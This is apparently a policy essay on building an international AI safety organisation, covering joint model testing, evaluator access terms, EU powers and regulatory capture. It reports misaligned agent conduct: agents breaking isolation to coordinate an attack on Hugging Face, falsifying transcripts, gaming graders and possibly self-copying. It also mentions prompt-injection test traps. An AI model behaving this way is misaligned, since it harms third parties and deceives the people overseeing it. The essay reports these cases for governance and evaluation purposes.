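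Safeguards were slightly weaker outside English, even in widely used languages such as Japanese and Mandarin, but every language stayed within roughly 10 to 15% of the English results. Safeguards were weakest against jailbreaking and strongest in protecting intellectual property. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning and then gave part of the harmful instructions. An automated judge could easily misclassify such an answer as a refusal, and Vij and colleagues concluded that people still need to check the subtler cases.

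These results are tentative. The institutes used the answers from a single run in each language, had few people to check them, and translated many prompts too literally. Both models had open weights and dated from 2024. The Network therefore needed no company's permission to test them, but the results are weak evidence about the frontier models of 2026. The report also doesn't show which scores belong to which model. This probably made it easier for members to agree on publication, but it makes the scores useless to anyone choosing between the two.

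The third round tested AI agents, which act through tools such as email and web browsers. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The European Union's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cyber tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The United States was again the only member not listed as taking part.

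*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) lists 158 tasks on fraud and leaks, which the institutes used in nine languages. Some tasks asked an agent directly for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but contained a trap. For example, a file the agent had to read might include a hidden instruction to send money to a stranger, or tweets it had to post might include a password. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task outright, so a model could not get a good score by refusing everything.

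Seah and colleagues treat the scores as secondary, because testing agents was so new that members mainly wanted to learn how to do it. Few public tests for agents existed, so the institutes rewrote questions meant for chatbots, turning "how can I do this" into "do this for me". All the tools were simulated, which kept the tests from causing real harm but made them less realistic. Translation was also harder than before, because the institutes had to decide which parts of a tool's code a programmer in each country would write in the local language.

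In December 2025, members met in San Diego to work out what they agreed on. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published before the AI summit in India in February 2026, lists eight points of agreement:

- Evaluators should decide what a test is for before they run it.
- They should describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should match the set-up to the purpose, since finding the most a model can do takes different methods from measuring ordinary use.
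- They should check the quality of their results, for instance by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
- They should explain the main findings in terms that non-specialists can follow.
- They should state how uncertain the results are and make the tests realistic.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Most of these would be uncontroversial in any experimental science. Members had not settled the harder questions of whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the measured ability could lead to harm, what to test first when money is short, which details to keep secret, how flexible a standard report should be, and how to test a whole AI system as opposed to the model inside it. A government deciding whether a model is safe to release would need answers to several of these questions.

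Members also came to the talks with their own interests. The American institute, CAISI, hosted the meeting. Its parent agency, NIST, said afterwards that the emerging consensus reflected many of CAISI's existing efforts and that CAISI would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the Network. This suggests that the members with the most technical staff will have the most influence over what counts as good practice, even in a group that decides by consensus, though it doesn't make the eight points wrong.

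The next document, *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, July 2026), is more practical. It tells outside evaluators how to choose an existing test, how to check that the answers weren't in the model's training data, and how to record each change they make while trying to get the model's best performance. Every model should be scored the same way, but the prompts can differ, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look less able than it is. The document also warns that automated marking tempts evaluators to measure whatever a machine can score easily, and tells them to compare a sample of the marks with human judgments.

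It covers only automated tests of models, mostly tests of capability. It leaves out agents, attempts to break safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also leaves out propensity evaluations, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so it has little to offer on alignment. The Network says it may cover these areas later.

AISI reports that individual members have written about three of the open questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test whole systems. Canada's institute argued for as much openness as possible, except for material such as test questions on biological weapons. France's institute advised evaluators with little money to start from the decision a test should inform and to try light tests before expensive ones. These are members' own papers, not agreed positions. Agents are the next priority for joint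 guidance.

### A shared assessment of the evidence

Unlike grants and joint tests, which produce new evidence, the International AI Safety Report assesses existing evidence. The British government commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with the support of 28 countries and the European Union. An interim version was made public in May 2024, followed by the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Britain has paid for the work, and AISI provides the secretariat.

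According to Pouget and colleagues, governments limited the interim version to the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and the methods for managing them. Writers from various countries and disciplines drafted it under Bengio, who as chair had full editorial control. A panel with representatives of thirty countries, the EU and the UN could comment and record dissent but could not block publication. The Irish representative used this right to object that the tone was "excessively negative". A second group of senior advisers came from universities, companies, civil society and governments.

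This procedure is much faster than the one for climate science. The IPCC typically takes five to seven years to complete a full assessment, and representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line. That makes the findings hard for those governments to disown, but critics have accused the IPCC of softening its predictions to reach agreement. The biodiversity panel, IPBES, is a compromise in which member states help decide what an assessment covers and approve the summary, usually with less scrutiny of each line. The AI Safety Report gives governments less power than either panel does, and depends heavily on the judgment and reputation of one person.

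Even a yearly report was too slow, so Bengio's team published two shorter updates in October and November 2025, one on capabilities and one on safeguards. Because the field moves quickly, much of the important research on AI appears before peer review, and the interim report used some of it. The report had no way to include confidential company data or classified information, so its coverage of frontier AI was limited to what developers chose to publish.

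The UN Scientific Panel covers many of the same subjects as the report under its wider mandate. Pouget and colleagues argued that no single process could be inclusive, fast and technically deep at once. On that view, the panel could draw on the report for technical detail and concentrate on what the evidence means for countries at different stages of development. The panel and the report team could at least agree on which of them examines each subject in depth.

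Pouget and colleagues also suggested three permanent hosts for the specialised report: the Network, whose future was uncertain; the OECD, whose membership is rather exclusive; and the International Science Council, which is less politically contentious but has weaker funding. An international AI safety organisation would be a fourth candidate. If the report found that nobody knew whether a safeguard works, the organisation could pay for an experiment to find out or ask the Network to run one, which the other candidates couldn't easily do.

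AISI, the UK's national institute, currently runs the Alignment Project, coordinates the Network and supports the Safety Report. This makes it easier for the three to share staff and ideas, but a cut to AISI's budget could weaken them all. Moving even one of the three to an international body would reduce that risk.

### A central laboratory

Member states of the physics laboratory CERN pool their money to build machines that no single European country could easily have built alone. Twelve European countries founded it in 1954, and members pay in proportion to national income. It employs about 2,500 people, while more than 10,000 visiting scientists use its equipment, most of whom stay on the payroll of their own universities. Member states approve the programme and budget, and committees of scientists choose among proposed experiments.

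A similar laboratory for alignment could do things that separate grants can't. If the Alignment Project had divided the full £5 million of AWS credits equally among its sixty projects, each would have received about £83,000. That is enough for many small experiments, but not for training a large model repeatedly with small changes to see which ones matter. A laboratory could give its whole computing budget to one such experiment. It could also employ engineers for years at a time, keep sensitive models in one secure place, and negotiate with each company once on behalf of all its researchers.

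The comparison with CERN is weakest on equipment, which matters most. Physicists go to CERN because its accelerator is the best in the world. The best AI models belong to companies, and a public laboratory would have to borrow them or study something less advanced. In explaining its gift to the Alignment Project, OpenAI says that research requiring frontier models and a lot of computing power is often difficult for outsiders, but that companies have no particular advantage in many other kinds of research. OpenAI has an interest in this division of labour, which leaves the work on frontier models to companies like itself, but there is some truth in it, since mathematicians can prove theorems about alignment without a laboratory.

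The best use of a central laboratory may lie between these two. Baines and colleagues learned much from open models, the largest with about 110 billion parameters. Larger experiments of this kind would be too expensive for most universities but would not require a company's latest model. The results might not carry over to the frontier, so the laboratory would need some access to current models to check the most important findings. The laboratory would still be useful if that access were limited or late.

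Ho and colleagues raised a second objection, that the laboratory could draw safety researchers away from companies. Universities could also lose researchers who would have taught the next generation. CERN's model partly answers this objection, because most of its scientists are visitors who keep their posts at home. Visits from AI company staff would be harder to arrange, because the companies would worry about trade secrets and the laboratory would worry about the visitors' loyalties.

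The danger of spreading harmful capabilities is harder to deal with. CERN's founding convention rules out work for military purposes and requires it to publish its results or make them generally available. An alignment laboratory could not safely follow the publication rule in full. Methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities are sensitive, and even a better way of controlling a model can make it a more useful product. Each additional member state would also give more people a claim to see the work. The laboratory could publish most of its research and keep a small restricted section, but members outside that section might doubt that their contributions were worthwhile.

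It would also take time. A UNESCO conference backed the idea of a European physics laboratory in 1950, CERN's convention came into force four years later, and its first accelerator started in 1957. Renting computing power would be quicker than building an accelerator, but governments would still have to agree on a site, a budget and security rules. In November 2025 the European Commission launched a more modest project called RAISE, a "virtual" institute for AI research, with €107 million for the pilot. It follows a promise by the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to pool Europe's resources for AI as CERN does for physics. RAISE covers AI and its uses across science, so alignment is likely to be a small part of it.

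An organisation with little money could sensibly start with shared computing time and visiting posts at existing institutes. If researchers used these heavily and still couldn't run the experiments they needed, the case for a building and a permanent staff would be much stronger.

### Shared limits

Unequal access to computing power affects which questions researchers ask as well as how many they can answer. Researchers with small budgets will tend to choose theory or small models, whether or not these are the best way to study the problem. The organisation could reserve computing time for questions that the Safety Report or the UN Scientific Panel have identified as important.

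Because developers keep their methods secret, it is hard for outside researchers to know whether they are studying the right problems. A university may spend a year fixing a weakness in a method that companies have already abandoned. Developers could prevent some of this waste, without handing over a model, by telling researchers which published techniques still resemble their own.

The grants were quick by academic standards but slow compared with AI progress. The Alignment Project announced its awards almost seven months after launching, and the midtraining study appeared about seven months later. At the pace the UN Scientific Panel reported, AI agents' capacity for software tasks doubled at least twice in that time. Small grants decided within a few weeks would suit urgent questions better, though reviewers would have less time to spot weak proposals. Larger, slower grants still make sense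 for theory that doesn't depend on any particular model.

Researchers in poorer countries have had only a small part in this work. Applicants to the Alignment Project came from 42 countries and winners from eight. The fund normally pays monthly in arrears, which is difficult for institutions that can't cover salaries in the meantime. A lead applicant must also have an employment contract with the host institution, which excludes most doctoral students. Pouget and colleagues note that the countries involved in the first Safety Report were mostly rich.

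The Network has tested models in Hindi and Telugu, although no Indian institute is a member. Kenya is its only African member. Besides translating, Kenya's institute wrote ten new fraud tasks for the tests of agents, including phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools they required. An international organisation could pay for more work like this, in advance where necessary, and let institutes outside the Network propose what to test.

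## What do companies provide, and on what terms?

The organisation could use grants to hire testers, rent computing power and study models with public weights, but much of the evidence it would need about the newest systems stays inside a few companies. Outside Europe, these companies have mostly decided for themselves who gets access and what those people may publish.

### What only developers hold

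Companies often use a new model internally long before they release it. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the most severe risks may arise in this period. A misaligned model might set up unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with the training of its successor. An external evaluator who first sees the model shortly before release can't rule out that this has already happened.

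Training records help to show why a model behaves well. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it's hard to tell whether training simply taught the model to game them (Cotra, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, 2026). To find out, a researcher would want the training data and checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different stages of training). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes joint research of this kind with OpenAI, which found that models can increasingly favour what their grader rewards over what users ask for as reinforcement learning (training by reward) goes on. Testing only the finished model would not show that trend.

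Incident logs and monitoring records show what models have done in ordinary use, which matters more as models get better at recognising tests. The most useful records include the raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. Companies generally keep these notes private, partly because competitors could train on them.

Rare failures take a lot of computing power to find. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 runs, a tester needs about 30,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each run is a long task that costs $10, the test would cost $300,000. Companies also limit how quickly customers can send requests, so a tester with enough money may still need the developer's help.

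Engineers know what the records mean and which ones are missing. Without talking to them, an outsider can read a company's safety procedures but will struggle to learn whether anyone follows them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

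### The terms compared

The British and American institutes were the first government bodies to test frontier models before release. In August 2024, the US institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Britain's institute has similar voluntary arrangements, including one with Google DeepMind from December 2025 that also covers shared data and joint publications. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it had given its outside assessors early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the version it planned to launch. It named both governments' institutes among the bodies it worked with.

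OpenAI also said it reports assessors' findings in its own documentation "where possible and relevant", which leaves part of the publishing to the company. But the institutes have published unflattering results themselves. In their joint report on an Anthropic model in November 2024, they noted that publicly known jailbreaks got past most of the built-in safeguards the American testers tried.

Anthropic announced broader terms in October 2026. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) describes "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR staff have company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's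 own risk-assessment team can. Anthropic can require some redactions but can't veto METR's reports. Anthropic's other evaluators, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude. This is a sensible way to handle secrets, provided the public has good reason to trust the evaluators.

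OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers assessments by four organisations with different tasks. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date and can set its own priorities within that run. METR and OpenAI have also preliminarily agreed on a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring.

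Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (getting a good score without doing the task as intended). Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. Such work could still make models safer, but it's a different service from telling the public whether they are safe.

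The table sets out the main terms, with a dash where a term is unclear.

| Outsider | Scope | Length | Payment | Redaction and delay | Veto and right to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British and US institutes | New models before and after release | In the US, up to 30 days before release under the June 2026 order | Public budgets | — | Some results appear in institutes' reports, others in companies' documents |
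| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and systems, for risk assessment | — | None under METR's usual policy, but free model use | Anthropic can require redactions; METR can disclose that it did | No veto; METR publishes its assessments |
| METR at OpenAI | One large training run; monitoring to follow | — | None under METR's usual policy, but free model use | OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delay | METR publishes independently |
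| Apollo at OpenAI | Covert behaviour in training, tests and internal use | Four months, six staff | — | As above, but OpenAI can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports; limits on using what employees say |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions | Transluce controls the text, but can't publish results on internal-only models |
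| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals during training | — | — | As for METR at OpenAI | Publishes findings as the work goes on |

The restriction on internal-only models is probably the most serious in the table. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its staff will have access to at least one such model but can publish results only on released models. If Apollo is right that severe risks can arise before release, the public won't hear about some of the most important findings. The complete report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority over the company should at least see it.

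Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from gossip and misunderstandings, but an employee's warning about a missing record may never reach the public, because the record that would confirm it is missing. Apollo can at least disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something.

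In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". Critics told NPR that the November terms fall well short. Von Arx objected that assessors can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees at all. If someone OpenAI hasn't pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

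The critics seem right about the promise, because nobody could hold OpenAI to what Altman had said. The companies had also pledged in a White House accord to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge was so general that almost any terms would satisfy it. The November agreements are still an improvement on testing a finished model from outside.

An international organisation could publish minimum terms and refuse to call an assessment independent if it doesn't meet them. It could build on existing terms. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's own principles include time for the company to fix problems before assessors publish them. A delay is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit. Security researchers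 often allow 90 days, but a frontier model can be close to replacement by then, so the organisation would want a short limit on the delay and an exception for urgent warnings.

### What deeper access buys

METR has examined Anthropic's models at several levels of access, which gives some idea of how useful each level is. Before Claude Mythos 5 was released in June 2026, METR had access to the model through an API, which lets outside software send it requests, and received a little extra information (METR, 2026). It tested the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model did too well for METR to put an upper limit on its abilities from those tasks alone, but METR thought the model probably couldn't fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

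In a review published in May, METR (2026) also used documents to examine Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. It found that the argument relied too heavily on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion, but only because of later evidence from elsewhere. METR had access to non-public material, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. It could not have found the survey error with API access alone.

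The most extensive access led to the strongest conclusions but the least public evidence. Three weeks after Anthropic announced the new arrangement, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but according to the report, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted and to list the kinds of evidence affected.

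In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Anthropic's promise not to veto findings therefore seems to have held in at least one case where the company may not have welcomed the conclusion.

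Readers still have to take much of this on trust. Experts could reasonably disagree about the hidden evidence, much of which METR says had several plausible interpretations. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that nobody can develop safety standards from opaque judgments. On this view, it is too early to talk of "auditing" AI companies, because the science of measuring loss of control is not mature enough and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check.

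I think this is a good reason not to issue certificates, but a weaker reason to wait for better science before seeking access. The organisation could reduce the problem by asking a second reader, such as a national institute with suitable security, to review the complete version of a report and state publicly whether the evidence supports it. Companies would have to trust one more body with their secrets, but the public would no longer depend on a single group's judgment.

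### The Frontier Model Forum

Companies also share safety information with each other. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit, in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the next year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. For instance, a company that discovers a new way to get past safeguards against biological misuse can warn the others before attackers try it on them.

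The Forum publishes reports on subjects such as evaluation methods and risk thresholds, but outsiders can't read the warnings that members exchange, so it is hard to judge how often members use the channel or what they leave out. Some of this secrecy is justified, since publishing an unfixed flaw would help attackers. Competition law also gives companies reason to keep such exchanges narrow. But a government or smaller developer outside the Forum may face the threats described in these warnings without knowing about them.

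Aviation has a partial solution. Since 1976, American pilots and air traffic controllers have been able to report safety problems in confidence to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. NASA removes identifying details and publishes the reports in a database. An international AI safety organisation could similarly receive the Forum's warnings and publish anonymous summaries once members had fixed the problem. But there are so few frontier developers that readers might easily guess which company a summary was about.

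### The Hugging Face inquiry

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI had the best records but missed what was happening, so the case is a useful test of what outsiders can add.

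OpenAI let two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, work on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free API credits. That is several times what each team in Britain's Alignment Project would have received if Amazon's cloud credits had been split equally.

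The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They established that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed to attack mainly to learn how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. Nobody could have worked this out by testing the released models. The finding about motive is particularly useful because it connects the attack to how developers reward their models.

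METR also got more data when it asked. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. After METR raised questions in its draft reports and noted that the data was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back twice and gave it a broader set of transcripts. On the third visit, the investigators discovered that a term common in the agents' messages, which they had taken for a project phase, was an agent's name. With only the first visit, they might have left that mistake in the final report.

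OpenAI chose the dates the inquiry covered, and the inquiry left out earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. METR could describe what the agents did, but couldn't judge whether OpenAI had taken reasonable precautions or whether its fixes would work. Air accident investigators have much more freedom. Under international aviation rules, the investigator in charge must have unhampered access to the wreckage and all relevant records, and an airline can't exclude its own maintenance from the investigation.

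The evidence had gaps even within its scope. The data did not capture all of the agents' communication, and there was so much data that METR relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, though it describes these agents as often unreliable. The agents under investigation had also falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI limited the public report to thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than a hundred. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to METR's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

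The UN Scientific Panel had no access of its own, so its September brief on the break-in relied on published evidence. The brief could inform 193 governments of the incident, many of which have no institute able to interpret a long technical report. Because the Panel could not check METR's account against the transcripts or fill the gaps left by the inquiry's scope, any agreement between the brief and that account adds little confidence.

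An organisation could do better than either with an advance agreement that let it start an inquiry within days, choose the period to examine and look at the company's response. Companies might accept this more easily before an incident than during one, when their lawyers will be worrying about lawsuits.

### The price of goodwill

An evaluator that depends on voluntary access has a reason to avoid offending the companies that grant it. METR wrote in its report on the break-in that it knew a harsh investigation might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected judgment calls in drafting and redaction, but it still stands by its conclusions.

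For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly have started small unauthorised deployments, but not ones that would be hard to shut down. No company had the right to approve the public report, but until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without readers learning that it had taken part.

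METR also says it contested redactions only when it had relatively strong reasons, and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. These choices probably helped bring four rivals into one study, but they also removed some of the information a government would most want, such as which company had the weakest safeguards.

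Evaluators are likely to drop smaller criticisms first, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an evaluator expects to do ten more assessments at a company, and a particular criticism carries a 10% risk of losing them all. Publishing it would lose the evaluator one assessment on average. The evaluator should still publish a finding that reveals a serious danger, because that is worth far more than one assessment, but a minor but embarrassing point may not be worth that loss. Over several years, the public could get accurate warnings about the largest risks and a flattering picture of everything else.

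The risk of losing access after public criticism may be lower than evaluators fear. METR publicly called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May 2026, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before. But one case is weak evidence about other companies, and the relationship might change if a report threatened a major product launch.

Companies can also fail to provide the access they agreed to. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should test their models before release. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta were about to release new models without first giving Britain's institute access. OpenAI later cooperated, but the institute had no means of making it do so.

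The organisation could weaken this pressure, which its own integrity can't remove, by working with several companies, so that losing one would harm it less, and by announcing every withdrawal. It could also offer companies something valuable in return. If a dozen governments accepted its results, a developer that left would have to go through a dozen separate tests.

### Legal powers in Europe

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, can examine a developer's models without the developer's agreement. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the Office. The Office can demand documents from a developer and, if these are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, evaluate the model. It can also evaluate one of the most capable models to investigate a large-scale risk, particularly after an alert from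 the panel of independent scientists that advises it.

For these evaluations, the Commission can require access to a model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can appoint outside experts to do the work. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concerns, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model or order its removal from the European market. A developer that refuses access or supplies misleading information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 2026 amendment that postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems didn't postpone these powers.

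| | Voluntary agreement | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts an assessment | The company, or both sides | The Commission |
| Who sets the scope | Both sides, with the company's consent | The Commission, within the Act's limits |
| What happens if the company refuses | It may lose some reputation | Fines and possible restrictions on the model |
| Models used only inside the company | Possible, if the company agrees | Uncertain |
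| Publication | Depends on the agreement | The Commission must protect trade secrets |

In the calculation above, legal powers reduce the 10% risk to almost nothing, because a company can't end an evaluation by withdrawing its invitation. An evaluator working for the Commission could therefore report minor failings as well as major ones with little risk of losing access.

These powers have an important gap, however, because the Act applies mainly to models that developers put on the European market and exempts research and development before that point. The code of practice for these models calls for risk assessment throughout a model's life, but it is not clear how far the Commission could go with a model that never leaves the company. One of the models in the Hugging Face attack was internal, but the attack did not test the Commission's enforcement powers because it happened about three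 weeks before they began.

California has closed part of this gap. Since January 2026, its law has required large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But the law gives the state no right to test a model, so officials rely mostly on developers' own findings.

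Regulators with legal powers still need cooperation. A company that receives an order for documents will hand over what the order describes, but it may not mention a more revealing file that the regulator didn't know to ask for. OpenAI's willingness to prepare new datasets for METR would be hard to reproduce by order. The Commission also needs people who can do the work. METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance, but it relies on the goodwill of the same developers for most of its other research. If the Commission appointed METR to evaluate one of them, some of the old pressure to keep that developer's goodwill could return.

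The easiest way for an international organisation to benefit from these powers may be to supply experts. The Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts, so the organisation's staff could take part in an evaluation it had no authority to order. Sharing the results more widely would be harder. The Commission can exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under suitable agreements, but the Act doesn't provide for giving it to an international organisation. Member states would probably have to arrange that in the organisation's founding treaty or in a separate agreement with the EU.

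### When the home government intervenes

A developer can promise access in good faith and then lose the power to provide it. In June 2026, a US government directive suspended two of Anthropic's models, and a contract between Anthropic and a foreign evaluator could not have overridden it. An executive order on testing before release that same month was voluntary, but the directive showed that the government was also willing to give companies orders.

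A government could have good reasons for such a suspension, such as a newly discovered danger, and the organisation might support it. But it could also stop an evaluation halfway through, or prevent outsiders from examining the model that had alarmed the government. American export rules are another complication, because they can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export. An international team would almost by definition include people affected by these rules.

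The organisation would therefore need an understanding with the developer's home government as well as the developer. It could ask for notice before a suspension, permission to finish tests already under way, and the right to keep and publish lawfully obtained results. Washington may refuse some of this, especially for models it considers important to national security. If so, the organisation should know before it makes a single model central to its work, and should keep enough open models and partners in other countries to continue without that model.

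## How could companies capture the organisation?

Capture occurs when a public body's decisions gradually shift away from the public interest and towards the interests of those it oversees. Companies can cause this shift through staff, who often sincerely believe they are doing a good job. Capture is easy to suspect but hard to prove because ordinary cooperation involves many of the same meetings, grants and shared experts.

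In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often want regulation and tend to get the kind that suits them. The state can pay them subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitute products and support prices. A rule that raises a price slightly costs each customer too little to fight over, while the few firms that gain have good reason to organise. Stigler found that the weight limits American states set for trucks in the early 1930s tended to be stricter where trucks competed more directly with railways.

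Stigler's theory predicts who will win, but it doesn't help much in judging a single decision, and neither do broad definitions of capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes one from the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, in which capture is any process through which special interests affect what the state does. Under that definition, a company captures a safety tester even by correctly pointing out a mistake in a test.

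Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). Anyone alleging capture must first say what the public interest requires, in terms specific enough for others to dispute. They must then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, they must provide evidence that the industry intended this shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of it.

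Suppose the organisation drops a test for sabotage after a developer complains. Dropping it may have served the public if the test kept producing false alarms, and the complaint made no difference if the organisation had run out of money for the test. Showing capture requires evidence that the test worked and that the complaint ended it. Such evidence is often in a company's private files, so a lack of proof is only weak evidence that capture has not occurred. The organisation would have to watch for warning signs that fall well short of proof.

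Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. A weakly captured body still does more good than harm, although industry has reduced its value. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with a different body or none at all. Most of the plausible dangers for an AI safety organisation seem to be forms of weak capture, at least while it has no power to license or ban anything.

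### Five channels

Company funding tends to capture an organisation slowly. The organisation hires people with a grant, and a few years later their salaries depend on its renewal. The company may never have to ask for anything, because managers can guess which projects would put the grant at risk and propose others instead. Unequal treatment of donors and non-donors would be a sign of capture. If the organisation took a month to publish a flaw in a non-donor's model and six months to publish an equally serious one in a donor's, it should have to explain why. Accepting company money, as Britain's Alignment Project does, isn't a sign of capture by itself.

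Companies can also control information by withholding it or by sending so much technical material that only other companies have the resources to respond. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls the second method information capture. Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) studied how the US Environmental Protection Agency wrote 90 standards for toxic air pollution. Before the agency published its proposals, industry had about 170 times as many informal contacts with it as public interest groups did.

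*Law Proofing the Future* lists three conditions that make capture more likely: fast innovation, a wide gap in knowledge between industry and regulators, and resources concentrated in a few firms. Frontier AI has all three. At a UN briefing in July 2026, Maria Ressa, the journalist who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel with Yoshua Bengio, said that only developers can see how their systems behave in the real world and that everyone else gets what those developers choose to share. In ordinary cooperation, the organisation can check some of what it receives and sometimes finds against the company. It would be more worrying if independent data repeatedly showed that its earlier conclusions had wrongly favoured companies.

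People who move between companies and the organisation bring skills, friendships and assumptions. The organisation needs their skills, since many of the best testers have worked for developers. But an official who hopes for a job may avoid upsetting a future employer. As Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak hosted the Bletchley Park summit and set up the country's AI institute. In October 2025, 15 months after leaving office, he became a paid adviser to Microsoft and Anthropic. He said he would give the pay to charity, and the official watchdog on such appointments told him not to lobby the government for either company. This does not show that he favoured them in office.

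Research on other agencies is mixed on whether the prospect of a private-sector job makes officials more lenient. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But deHaan, Kedia and colleagues (2015) found that lawyers who left the US Securities and Exchange Commission for private law firms had generally been tougher in enforcement, perhaps because a tough record advertised their skills. An official's move to a company is therefore poor evidence of capture on its own. It is more useful to compare the official's past decisions about that company with their decisions about its rivals.

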